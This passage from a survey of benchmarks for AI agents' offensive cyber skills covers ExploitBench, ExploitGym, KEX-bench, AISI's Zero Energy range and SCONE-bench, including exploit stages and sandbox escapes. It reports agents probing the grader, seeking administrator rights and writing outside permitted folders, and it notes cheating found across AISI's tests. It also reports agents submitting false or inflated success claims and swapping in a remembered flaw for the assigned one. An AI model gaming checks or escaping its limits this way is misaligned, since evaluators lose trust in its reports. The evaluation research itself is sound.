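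The stronger models also failed in different ways. Opus 4.8 failed to identify who should be barred from what in 59% of its unsuccessful attempts, compared with 35% for all six models. GPT-5.4 more often pursued the wrong target. In Gitea, a program for sharing code, a collaborator with read-only access could obtain an unpublished release. Opus 4.8 identified that this was forbidden, while GPT-5.4 reported four other genuine defects in the program but missed this one.

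Yang and colleagues then chose ten flaws on which all six agents had failed, added two newer models, and allowed 60 minutes and $50 per attempt. Only 8 of the 160 planned attempts succeeded, and five of those finished within the original limits, so the extra time and money helped little. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, with four successes in 20 attempts. GPT-6 Astra refused all 20 of its tasks, so the test did not measure how well the newest models handle these flaws.

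Authentication bypasses are harder to test separately from other flaws. CVE-Bench counts an administrator login as a success, but an agent can often get administrator access through SQL injection, so a success is weak evidence that the agent can find a mistake in the login rules.

### Misconfigured machines and cloud accounts

Tests on misconfigured systems often give the agent an ordinary user's account on the system. *Enhancing Linux Privilege Escalation Attack Capabilities of Local LLM Agents* (2026) uses 12 Linux machines, each with one planted weakness, such as a reused password or a secret left in a settings file. The agent has to gain full control of the machine, a step called *privilege escalation*. The study's main purpose was to improve small models that run on a user's own hardware, and it compared them with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The search is easier than on a real system,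 because every machine is certain to contain a weakness that leads to full control.

In mid-2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a harder test on a copy of the cloud platform its own researchers use. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes the two-week exercise, which used several models. The platform ran on Amazon's cloud service and had no planted weaknesses. The agents started with a researcher's normal access and tried to reach data that researchers should not be able to read.

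An AI agent working alone found a real misconfiguration that let an ordinary user impersonate others and read their data. A security researcher who directed a model and approved each of its actions also found it. Exploiting it took five steps. AISI's engineers could follow the steps once they saw them, but thought a routine review would probably have missed the attack. One model, which AISI did not name, found the attack for less than £150.

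This is good evidence that models can find and exploit misconfigurations that experts have overlooked, and a model could not have remembered the answer from published reports. But the evidence comes from one organisation's platform. Nobody knows how many other misconfigurations the platform contained, so the exercise gives no success rate to compare with the AnonVul scores.

A basic commercial alert system flagged nothing that the autonomous agent did, but a more advanced one detected its repeated attempts to take on other users' credentials.

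### Smart contracts, where success is measured in money

A *smart contract* is a program that holds money on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, and pays it out according to fixed rules. Many flaws in these programs are logic flaws. For example, a lending contract might let borrowers influence the price it uses to value their collateral, so they could borrow far more than the collateral is worth.

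Testers do not need to know every rule of every smart contract, because one rule covers most cases: a stranger should not be able to take other people's money. In SCONE-bench, which Anthropic developed with the research programme MATS, an agent has to find a flaw in a contract and write an exploit that takes the money in a simulation, without being told which rule is broken. Its score is the value of what it takes.

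The 2025 version used 405 real exploits from 2020 to 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows leading AI models racking up millions* reports simulated thefts of up to $4.6 million by Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. In a separate experiment, agents examined 2,849 new contracts and found two previously unknown flaws. GPT-5's exploits earned a simulated $3,694, while running the model cost about $3,476, or about $1.22 per contract. The profit was $109 per exploit, so a real attacker would barely have broken even.

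*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) used 12 exploits that became public after the training data of every tested model ended, to rule out remembered exploits. Claude Mythos Preview exploited all 12 contracts, worth a simulated $35 million. The next-best model took about $20 million. The comparison, published in May, covered only Anthropic's models.

Each model had eight tries at each contract, and the best one counted. If a single try works a quarter of the time, at least one of eight will work about 90% of the time. Counting the best try is reasonable for smart contracts, because an attacker can practise on a private copy. But 12 contracts is a small sample, so a model that exploits all 12 could still plausibly fail on about a quarter of similar contracts.

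The number of contracts exploited is a better measure of skill than the dollar totals. The totals depend on how much money each contract held and on exchange rates on the day of the real attack, so a single contract that held a lot of money can outweigh many that held little. Cheng and colleagues attribute Mythos Preview's lead largely to the fact that it was the only model to exploit every contract. They also estimate that the simulated revenue of Anthropic's best models has doubled every 0.7 months since Opus 4.5, but with 12 contracts, one more success can change that estimate considerably.

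### Zero Energy, a network with no planted route

An intruder in a company's network usually has to combine bad settings, stolen passwords and software flaws. Testers imitate this with a *cyber range*, a simulated network of many machines. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes one called The Last Ones, with a planted 32-step attack route across about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the route. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in April 2026, and Digital Watch reports that GPT-5.5 later did so in two of ten attempts.

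Zero Energy, a later range with stronger defences and no planted route, simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. According to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, the NCSC found no complete route to the goal. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had expected that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

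Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives details from AISI's technical report. The network had separate Windows domains for office work, administration and research, a dedicated computer for administrators, and software that watched each machine for attacks. An agent started on a machine connected to the network, without a password for any of the domains. It was told to recover the *hash* (a scrambled form) of the research administrator's password and given no hints.

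AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved it in 11 of 12 runs, at a median of $429 and 42.6 hours, and an infrastructure fault cut the other run short. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. The two Astra models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools. They also used knowledge of cryptography and Windows internals, so the range tests much more than the ability to spot misconfigurations.

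A misconfigured router made the task easier than AISI had intended. It let the models send traffic that appeared to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected internal servers without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI as calling this position "assumed compromise". The result is therefore weak evidence that the models could have got in from outside. AISI plans to test outside and inside starting positions separately in the next version. The misconfiguration was still a real flaw, though, and AISI's own checks had missed it.

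The network's security software ran automatically, but no person or AI system responded to alerts. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. A Windows feature that protects stored passwords was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small and used no cloud services, which is now unusual for a company.

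Zero Energy was in some ways harder to attack than a real network, because it had no forgotten old machines and no staff who might choose weak passwords. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* notes that it may be more secure than many real company networks. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own.

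GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes on one network show that it can repeat the attack, but they don't show how many other networks it could break into. The pass-or-fail score may also exaggerate the difference between the models. Irregular found a smaller gap in its September test on real software and hardware, where GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the challenges rated hard and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 17%. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "elite".

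### Who decides that a rule was broken?

In Zero Energy, the agent succeeds if it recovers the right hash. But if an agent reads another customer's invoice, a tester needs to know who was allowed to see it to tell whether that is a breach.

Yang and colleagues wrote this knowledge into a hidden checking program for each flaw. For 59 flaws, the program checks for a forbidden change in stored data, and for another 59, it checks for protected information in a reply. For the remaining 14, it checks for some other effect, such as a message to another system. The researchers confirmed that a known attack triggered each checker on the flawed application but not on a repaired copy. When they reviewed all the agents' runs, they found no false positives or missed successes.

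Such a checker detects only the flaw it was written for, so GPT-5.4 received no credit for the four defects it found in Gitea. The method also requires a flaw that somebody has already understood and fixed, so it cannot be used to assess new discoveries.

The agents were poor judges of whether their attacks had worked. Opus 4.8 submitted an attack in 48.5% of its attempts, but fewer than half of those submissions broke the intended rule. MiniMax M2.5 submitted one in 45.5% of its attempts, and only a tenth of those worked. If Yang and colleagues had accepted every submission, the two models would have looked almost equally good, although Opus 4.8 succeeded five times as often. Some rejected submissions may have shown other real flaws, but many mistakes were basic. For example, MiniMax M2.5 took a web server's standard success code as proof of a breach even though the page contained an "unauthorized"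 message.

For access control, a tester can replace some of this judgement by comparing two accounts. *AuthProbe* (2026) describes a tool that logs in as one user, Alice, and requests a record belonging to another, Bob. If Bob's record comes back, the tool reports a flaw. It produced no false positives on a properly protected application, but the applications in that study were artificial. On a real site, Bob's record might be a public profile that Alice is supposed to see, so somebody still has to specify which records are private.

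Tools that watch for forbidden requests in live traffic have the same difficulty, and their error rates vary widely. *BACGUARD* (2026) reports no false positives in 1,732 realistic requests, which is consistent with a true rate of up to 0.22%. The tool needs to know who owns each record to detect one user taking another's. *Cross-Evidence Authorization State Learning for Runtime Detection of Broken Object-Level Authorization* (2026) reports a false-positive rate of 33.65% on simulated traffic, counting requests sent for review as well as those blocked. If a site received 10,000 requests, 10 of them attacks, its staff would face about 3,360 false alarms at a rate of 33.65%, compared with 22 at 0.22%.

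An AI model can also write the checker. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026) used model-written checkers for 46 access control flaws in six applications, because the applications' own tests rarely covered the pages and user roles involved. This saves labour, but if the model misunderstands the rule, the checker will enforce the wrong one.

Testing with hidden secrets avoids arguments about intent, but capturing a secret doesn't prove that an agent used the intended flaw. In ExploitGym, which tests memory corruption, Mythos Preview captured 226 secrets, but Cheng and colleagues report that it used the intended flaw for only 157 of them. The difference matters to a tester who wants a success rate for one class of flaw, though not to an attacker. Agents may also get a secret by cheating, and AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its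 tests of cyber skills.

When AI agents test a live system, there is no known answer to check their reports against, so people who know the system have to judge them. In AISI's cloud exercise, the models that only read source code produced the most reports marked "high" or "critical". An experienced engineer found that many of these flaws were less serious than claimed or impossible to exploit. Some reports described choices AISI had made deliberately, and others described problems that another part of the code already prevented. This approach took the least effort to set up but ended up using the most staff time.

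## Tests that score each stage of a memory corruption exploit

A program can check most stages of a memory corruption exploit, so testers can record where an agent stopped without a person judging each attempt. ExploitBench does this for V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. KEX-bench tests single primitives in the Linux and Windows kernels.

### How ExploitBench checks each stage

Lee and Brumley chose 41 known flaws in V8. Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for such a flaw against the version of V8 then in use, even if the flaw is already public. The agents attacked ordinary release versions of V8 with its internal sandbox on. The agents were given the patch for each flaw but no input that triggers it. Each model had three runs at each flaw, with up to 300 turns per run.

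The 16 achievements, or flags, fall into five tiers.

| Tier | Flags | What the agent must show |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the code | 2 | The input runs the function and the lines that the patch changed |
| Triggering the flaw | 3 | The vulnerable version crashes, or behaves differently from the repaired one |
| Engine primitives | 4 | The agent can find and forge V8's objects, and read and write inside the sandbox |
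| General primitives | 5 | The agent can leak three kinds of address, and read and write outside the sandbox |
| Control | 2 | The agent can redirect execution to a chosen address, and run its own code |

Reaching the lowest tier is weak evidence of skill, because the patch shows where the faulty code is. Many patches also include a test that triggers some basic effect of the flaw.

Primitives are hard to fake. The grader hides a 64-bit random number outside the sandbox, which an agent would guess about once in 18 billion billion tries. The grader also runs each submission three times, with new random values and a new memory layout, and gives credit only if the exploit works every time. An agent that finds an address once and copies it into its exploit will fail on the next run. Agents submitted 429 exploits with fixed addresses, and none received credit.

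Printing the right answer doesn't work either, since the grader collects results through a separate channel. An exploit has to prove it can run code by changing the name of V8's main thread to a random string. JavaScript has no command for that, so an exploit that changes the name must already be running its own instructions.

Some agents looked for a way around the test. Lee and Brumley's audit flagged 19 cases in which an agent searched for information about the grader or tried to gain administrator rights, and two in which it tried to write files outside its permitted folder. None of these attempts earned credit.

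### Where models stopped in May 2026

The table shows the number of flaws on which each model reached each tier in at least one of its three runs. Each percentage is a number's share of the one before it, so it shows roughly how often a model that reached one tier also reached the next.

| Model | Reached the code | Triggered the flaw | Engine primitives | Crossed the sandbox | Ran code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
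| Claude Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 (90%) | 35 (95%) | 21 (60%) | 18 (86%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 (66%) | 13 (48%) | 2 (15%) | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 (58%) | 16 (70%) | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 (59%) | 12 (50%) | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41 | 21 (51%) | 10 (48%) | 0 | 0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 38 | 13 (34%) | 3 (23%) | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 16 (39%) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 40 | 6 (15%) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
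| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 (13%) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The percentages are approximate because an agent can sometimes gain an engine primitive without ever causing a crash.

GLM 5.1, Kimi K2.6, MiniMax M2.7 and Haiku 4.5 triggered some flaws but rarely or never turned them into primitives. Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each gained engine primitives on 10 to 16 flaws but almost never got past the sandbox. GPT-5.5 got past it on two flaws and redirected execution on one of them, but did not run its own code.

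The gap between Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview at the sandbox is probably not due to chance. If Opus 4.7 got past the sandbox at Mythos Preview's rate of 60%, its probability of failing on all 12 flaws would be about 1 in 60,000 (0.4¹²).

The sandbox was also the hardest stage for Mythos Preview. The model had engine primitives on 35 flaws and failed to cross the sandbox on 14 of them. Lee and Brumley write that it almost always went from engine primitives to general ones, but they counted only the 21 flaws on which it had done so.

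Lee and Brumley think the weaker models lacked skill rather than turns, because unsuccessful runs ended at widely varying points instead of mostly at the 300-turn limit. They also write that each stage takes about ten times as many turns as the one before, so a larger budget would not help much. Their own figures do not show such steep growth. On the flaws where Mythos Preview ran code, it had engine primitives by about turn 40, could read and write inside the sandbox by turn 60, and ran code between turns 110 and 200.

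The evidence about unused turns is better, but an agent that stops early may have given up. Lee and Brumley tested this with a second set of runs, in which the harness prompted agents to continue if they stopped early, to submit something after 50 turns without a grade, and to focus on the best achievement still within reach once they had used three quarters of their turns.

With coaching, GPT-5.5 gained engine primitives on 22 flaws instead of 13, so some of its earlier failures came from stopping too soon. But it crossed the sandbox on only one flaw, compared with two before. Opus 4.7 stayed at 12 flaws with engine primitives and crossed the sandbox once. Coaching therefore helped GPT-5.5 reach the sandbox but did little to get either model through it. Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse with coaching, falling from 16 flaws to 8, though technical failures also ended about three times as many of its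 runs early.

GPT-5.5 cost an average of $10 per run in Codex and $51 in the uniform harness. In Codex, it gained engine primitives on 20 flaws and ran code on one, the only time a publicly available model ran code in Lee and Brumley's results.

Mythos Preview cost an average of $204 per run, or about $25,000 for 123 runs. Including failed runs, that is roughly $1,400 for each flaw on which it ran code. This cost per flaw is well below Google's $10,000 reward, although the reward goes only to the first working exploit.

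### Why some reports say 21 instead of 18

Mythos Preview ran code on 18 flaws without coaching and on 16 with it. Cheng and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, combined the two sets of runs and reported a total of 21. Mythos Preview therefore ran code on 13 flaws in both sets, on five only without coaching and on three only with it. The total of 21 is based on six runs per flaw and the 18 on three, so 18 is the fairer number to compare with another model's three runs.

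The Decoder also reports 21 but attributes all of them to the coached runs. Confusingly, Mythos Preview also crossed the sandbox on 21 flaws without coaching.

Accounts of GPT-5.5 differ too. Cheng and colleagues say the public leaderboard listed it as running code by exploiting two flaws, one more than in Lee and Brumley's paper. On the website of the security company Bugcrowd, Brumley wrote that GPT-5.5 got past the sandbox for around 50% of the flaws, but in the paper it did so for no more than two of 41. GPT-5.5 gained engine primitives on close to 50% of the flaws in Codex or with coaching, so Brumley probably confused gaining primitives inside the sandbox with escaping it.

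### Which flaws were easier, and how reliable the exploits were

Weaker models did best on *type confusion* in WebAssembly, a compact code format that web pages can run alongside JavaScript. In a type confusion, the program treats one kind of data as another. Lee and Brumley explain that WebAssembly has few types, the relevant code is all in one place, and the route from a confused type to a primitive is short and documented. Flaws in V8's just-in-time compiler require more reasoning about how the engine optimises code, and the publicly available models gained no engine primitives from them.

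Mythos Preview ran code by exploiting six WebAssembly type confusions, three flaws in the compiler and related parts of the engine, and nine older flaws. Lee and Brumley conclude that the type of flaw hardly matters once a model is strong enough. The three successes with compiler and related flaws show that Mythos Preview could exploit flaws that every other model had failed to exploit. But three and six successes are too few to show that both types were equally easy for it to exploit, and the nine older flaws don't help to settle this because Lee and Brumley grouped them by age instead of type.

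An exploit's reliability depends on how often the agent manages to write one and how often the finished exploit works. On the 18 flaws where Mythos Preview ran code, it typically succeeded in two of its three runs.

How often the finished exploit works can matter more, because an attacker may get only one chance to use it on a real target. ExploitBench partly checks this by requiring an exploit to work three times in a row. An exploit that works half the time would pass only one time in eight. But agents may submit as often as they like and keep any credit they earn, so the same exploit would have about a 74% chance of passing at least once in ten submissions. The 18 successes therefore don't prove that all 18 exploits were dependable. Lee and Brumley also ran the exploits only on the exact version of V8 that the agents had practised on, so their test doesn't measure how well the exploits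 would work on other versions.

Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview wrote an exploit for CVE-2023-6702 that worked almost every time. The publicly known exploits for this flaw depended on luck. Lee had once discussed the plan the model used with someone who wrote an earlier exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complex. This is good evidence that the model was not just copying published work. Brumley gives another example, CVE-2024-0519, which had no public exploit. He judged Mythos Preview comparable to a well-trained specialist, though not yet equal to the best V8 experts.

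### A perfect score by September 2026

ExploitBench stopped being a difficult test within four months. When Epoch AI examined claims about Mythos Preview in June, it listed ExploitBench among the new tests that could still show differences between models. OpenAI's September announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives ExploitBench scores of 100% for GPT-6 Astra, 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 70% for Claude Opus 5.

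These percentages are not directly comparable with the scores on the public leaderboard. The leaderboard averages the share of flags an agent earns across its runs, according to Epoch AI. Mythos Preview averaged 9.55 of 16 flags without coaching, or about 60%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a more generous method, which combines the flags from five attempts at each flaw and gives all 16 if any attempt ran code. Some of the gap between Mythos Preview's 60% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 78.5% is therefore due to the scoring.

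A score of 78.5% also doesn't show how many flaws GPT-5.6 Sol fully exploited. The model could have run code on 32 flaws and earned almost nothing on the other nine, or run code on 21 and earned all nine flags up to the sandbox on the other 20. These two results would have very different implications for Chrome's defences.

GPT-6 Astra's 100% is clearer, because it means the model ran code in at least one of five attempts at each of the 41 flaws. It did this even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested. But a model can fail often and still score 100%. If it succeeded in 60% of its attempts at every flaw, it would have about a two in three chance of a perfect score.

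OpenAI suspects that GPT-6 Astra's score is too high because the model remembered old flaws from its training data. In one attempt, the model had the description and patch for CVE-2023-6702, the flaw that Mythos Preview exploited reliably, but could not produce a working exploit. It then recalled a different flaw in the same old version of V8 and exploited that one to run code instead.

Lee and Brumley argue that ExploitBench's checks need no second step to confirm that an agent used the intended flaw, but GPT-6 Astra's substitution shows that they do. The 41 results may therefore not be separate measurements, because one remembered exploit might work on several of the old versions.

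OpenAI therefore built a newer version of the test, which has 20 serious V8 flaws from June to August 2026, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0% on this version and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%. OpenAI describes these scores as how often each model got code to run. Since 39% of 20 flaws is 7.8, the 39% score must be an average over repeated attempts.

Much of the drop from 100% to 39% could come from the change of measure, so the drop is not strong evidence on its own that memory had raised the original score. If GPT-6 Astra had a 39% chance of success in each attempt at every new flaw, it would succeed at least once in five attempts on about 92% of them (1 − 0.61⁵). Some flaws are harder than others, so the best-of-five figure would be lower than 92%, and memory may explain much of the remaining gap. The recent versions of V8 may also be better defended. In some of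 its exploits, GPT-6 Astra used two further flaws that nobody had reported. OpenAI ran these tests on a version of the model with fewer restrictions than ordinary users face.

None of this affects the comparison between the two models. GPT-6 Astra ran code about seven times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol on flaws too recent for Astra to have memorised.

The original ExploitBench can no longer show whether a later model is better than GPT-6 Astra, or how much harder a target GPT-6 Astra could exploit. Two models with perfect scores might differ greatly on newer software. Testers can still use the 41 flaws to compare what an exploit costs, how many turns it takes and how often single attempts succeed. They can also rank weaker models by score and learn from the stages at which those models stop.

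### Kernel primitives in KEX-bench

*Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar approach to operating system kernels. Its test, KEX-bench, has 45 tasks based on 40 known flaws, 20 in Linux and 20 in Windows. In each task, the agent has to produce one primitive but does not have to combine several into a full attack. It may make up to 200 tool calls on a Linux task and 300 on a Windows task.

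The targets are random, as in ExploitBench. An agent might have to make the kernel jump to a random address, or to read a random value that the testers have planted in the kernel's heap. On Windows, it has to write a chosen number to a chosen address. Jang and colleagues tested their Linux checks on 108 cases, which included working exploits, deliberate faults, and attempts to fool the checks with faked output, old answers and inputs that triggered the flaw without giving control. They ran each case three times, and the checks were right every time.

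In one version of each task, the agent gets a description of the flaw and the patch, much as in ExploitBench. In the other, it also gets a proof of concept. Jang and colleagues tested 11 combinations of model and harness, and Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code did best.

| Primitive | Tasks | Opus 4.6 without a proof of concept | Opus 4.6 with one | All 11 without | All 11 with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
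| Leak a kernel address (Linux) | 9 | 6 | 8 | 9% | 19% |
| Redirect execution (Linux) | 6 | 3 | 5 | 20% | 39% |
| Read from the heap (Linux) | 6 | 3 | 6 | 9% | 26% |
| Write to the heap (Linux) | 4 | 2 | 4 | 14% | 41% |
| Write to any address (Windows) | 20 | 1 | 8 | 1% | 15% |

The results don't give a single order of difficulty for the Linux primitives. Leaking an address was Opus 4.6's best task without a proof of concept, but it was one of the two worst for all 11 combinations together. The harness explains part of this difference. With a proof of concept, Sonnet 4.6 leaked an address in six of nine tasks in Claude Code and in none in OpenCode, another harness. It was slightly better at redirecting execution in OpenCode.

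The Windows and Linux results can't be compared fairly, though Windows looks much harder. The Windows tasks came without source code, used different tools and required a primitive that none of the Linux tasks did. Agents also got stuck earlier on Windows. Without a proof of concept, Opus 4.6 caused a confirmed crash in five of the 20 Windows tasks, compared with a confirmed kernel fault in 21 of the 25 Linux tasks.

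On Linux, the hard part was turning a fault into a primitive. Opus 4.6 did so in 14 of the 21 tasks where it caused a fault (67%), and GPT-5.4 did so in 5 of 17 (29%). Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code did so in 7 of 15 (47%), close to its 48% at the equivalent stage of ExploitBench. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because ExploitBench counts the best of three runs and KEX-bench allows only one. Still, Sonnet seems to have had similar trouble with this step in two very different kinds of software.

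The kernel tasks had no barrier like V8's sandbox. That probably explains why Opus 4.6 could redirect execution in three of six kernel tasks, while the newer Opus 4.7 never got past the sandbox in its uncoached runs on V8.

In one failed run, Opus 4.6 reliably triggered a flaw in Linux's network filtering code, then tried to leak an address by placing other data in the memory that the kernel had wrongly released. The data was the right size but had the wrong internal structure, so Opus could not read anything useful back. It used all 200 calls without trying the kind of data that would have worked.

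Opus 4.6 also had trouble choosing a goal when Jang and colleagues gave it complete Linux exploits and asked it to build new test tasks from them. It reproduced only 9 of the 20 tasks that people had built from the same flaws, although it found seven other valid ones. Jang and colleagues think it failed to estimate which primitive would be easiest to reach before committing to one. This gives some support to the view that experts contribute by deciding what to search for, at least for models of that generation. The paper is from September 2026, but the strongest models it tested, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, are weaker than Mythos Preview, so its results describe what models could do early that year.

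Jang and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 five more times on every task, with a proof of concept. On Linux it solved an average of 10.2 of the 25 tasks per run, and 21 at least once. On Windows it averaged 4.8 of 20, but solved only 7 at least once. If every task had been equally hard and each run independent, five runs would have solved about 23 Linux tasks and 15 Windows tasks. Repeated tries helped almost that much on Linux, but on Windows GPT-5.4 mostly solved the same few tasks again.

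Raising the call limit helped little on the hardest Windows tasks. Jang and colleagues chose five that GPT-5.4 had failed, doubled the limit to 600 calls and told the agent to persist. It solved one, on call 317, and used all 600 on each of the other four without solving them.

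## Tests with software defences switched on and off

ExploitBench keeps V8's defences on throughout, so its scores don't show how much those defences matter. ExploitGym, which Wang and colleagues published in May 2026, can test the same flaw with defences on or off.

### A crashing input and two hours

Of the 898 flaws in ExploitGym, 520 are in ordinary programs such as the video tool FFmpeg, 185 are in V8 and 193 are in the Linux kernel. The agent gets the source code, the compiled program, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but not the patch. It has one attempt of up to two hours to run its own code on a separate target and retrieve a secret. A judge model then checks the record of the attempt to see whether the agent used the assigned flaw.

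The judge model seems to have worked well here, although Lee and Brumley object to judge models. Wang and colleagues compared two judges with human experts on 58 attempts. GPT-5.5 agreed with the experts on all 58 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 56. In both of its mistakes, Claude credited an agent with exploiting the assigned flaw when the agent had used another.

Only a Claude judge reviewed the runs of Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. In the expert sample, the judge wrongly accepted 7% of the 28 attempts that had used another flaw. At that rate, about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would be errors.

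### Results with defences off

| Model | Ordinary programs (520) | V8 (185) | Linux kernel (193) | All (898) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 | 38 | 12 | 157 (17.5%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 | 27 | 22 | 120 (13.4%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 | 15 | 1 | 54 (6.0%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 15 (1.7%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 2 | 0 | 12 (1.3%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 (0.8%) |
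| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 (0.4%) |

GPT-5.5 cost an average of $34.55 per attempt. Including failures, that is about $260 for each successful exploit.

Success rates were about the same in V8 as in ordinary programs, which doesn't support Wang and colleagues' description of V8 as substantially harder. Mythos Preview exploited 21% of the flaws in each group, GPT-5.5 exploited 14% in ordinary programs and 15% in V8, and GPT-5.4 exploited 7% and 8%. The counts for V8 are lower mainly because the test has fewer V8 flaws. The other four models succeeded too rarely to show a difference.

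The kernel was clearly harder for most models. Most of the obstacles that Wang and colleagues list, such as shared memory and unpredictable timing, mean that the agent learns less from a failed attempt and has to work out more of the exploit by reasoning. Mythos Preview exploited only 6% of the kernel flaws. GPT-5.5 exploited 11%, not far below its rate on the other two groups, so how much harder the kernel is depends on the model.

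Some of the low scores are due to agents giving up. Opus 4.7 scored less than half as much as the older Opus 4.6, but it spent an average of 14 minutes on each flaw, while Opus 4.6 spent 67. Opus 4.7 often concluded early that a flaw was not exploitable. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks. The companies had switched off their safety filters for these tests. With OpenAI's standard filters on, GPT-5.5 produced no exploits.

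### Succeeding through a different flaw

Agents often captured the secret without using the flaw they had been given. Mythos Preview captured 226 secrets, 69 of them this way, and GPT-5.5 captured 210, 90 of them this way. If captures by any route count, the two models have similar success rates, at 25% and 23% of the tasks. Opus 4.6 made more than half of its 36 captures through other flaws. The main score counts only captures through the assigned flaw, which suits a company that wants to know how dangerous a particular flaw is.

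Wang and colleagues read the records and found that the agent usually noticed a more useful flaw near the assigned one, such as a neighbouring piece of code with weaker checks, and switched to it. More rarely, the agent decided that the assigned flaw could not be exploited and searched for another by reading the source code or, in a few cases, by feeding the program large numbers of generated inputs to see what would break.

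The programs were old versions, which makes such switches easier. An old version may contain several flaws that developers have since repaired, and a model may recall some from its training data. The agents had almost no internet access, so they could not look up published flaws, but the test does not distinguish flaws they discovered from flaws they recalled. So the 90 switches by GPT-5.5 are good evidence that it could find some way into old software, but weaker evidence that it could find flaws nobody knew about.

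### Results with defences on

ExploitGym has address randomization as an optional defence for ordinary programs, V8 and the kernel. Each also has a second optional defence: stack canaries for ordinary programs, the heap sandbox for V8, and, for the kernel, a restriction on *user namespaces*, a Linux feature that lets ordinary users reach more of the kernel's code. Wang and colleagues retested each model with defences on, using the tasks it had already solved. The table shows how many it solved again.

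| Model | Ordinary programs | V8 | Linux kernel | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 25 of 107 (23%) | 17 of 38 (45%) | 3 of 12 (25%) | 45 of 157 (29%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 10 of 71 (14%) | 3 of 27 (11%) | 8 of 22 (36%) | 21 of 120 (18%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 of 38 (5%) | 0 of 15 (0%) | 1 of 1 (100%) | 3 of 54 (6%) |

The other four models had 38 successes in total with defences off and none with defences on. The stronger the model, the larger the share of its exploits that still worked with defences on.

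The V8 results agree with ExploitBench, where Mythos Preview got past the sandbox on 60% of the flaws with which it reached the sandbox, and GPT-5.5 on 15% of its own. Two separately built tests therefore suggest that V8's defences stopped GPT-5.5 much more often than they stopped Mythos Preview. The kernel numbers are too small to compare this way, because the difference between 3 of 12 and 8 of 22 could easily be chance.

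In one V8 test, GPT-5.4 started from the five-line input that crashed only a debugging version of V8. With defences off, it got code running on the ordinary version in 71 minutes, at a cost of $15.80. It failed with defences on because it could no longer work out addresses reliably and the sandbox blocked later steps of its plan.

Even with defences on, attacking V8 in ExploitGym is easier than attacking a browser. ExploitGym uses a standalone copy of V8, so the agent does not have to escape Chrome's process sandbox.

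Rerunning only the solved tasks also makes the survival rates hard to interpret. Mythos Preview's 45 successes are 5.0% of all 898 flaws, and GPT-5.5's 21 are 2.3%. A full run with defences on might have produced more successes, because an agent that failed on a flaw the first time might have succeeded on a second try. The reruns also left out every task in which the agent had succeeded through a different flaw.

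Agents often fail to repeat a success, so the defences don't account for the whole drop in the reruns either. Suppose Mythos Preview would have repeated 70% of its 157 exploits, or about 110, on a second try with defences still off. Its 45 successes with defences on would then mean that the defences stopped 59% of its exploits, not 71%. A second run with defences off would have measured this effect.

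The reruns also switched on several defences together, so they can't show which one had the largest effect. They are still good evidence that ordinary defences made a big difference to the models of early 2026, because GPT-5.4's fall from 54 exploits to 3 is too large for failed repeats alone to explain.

### Longer time limits and the unknown ceiling

GPT-5.5 reached the two-hour limit on 36% of the flaws and Mythos Preview on 24%. Wang and colleagues therefore reran Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 on every flaw, with defences off and six hours per flaw.

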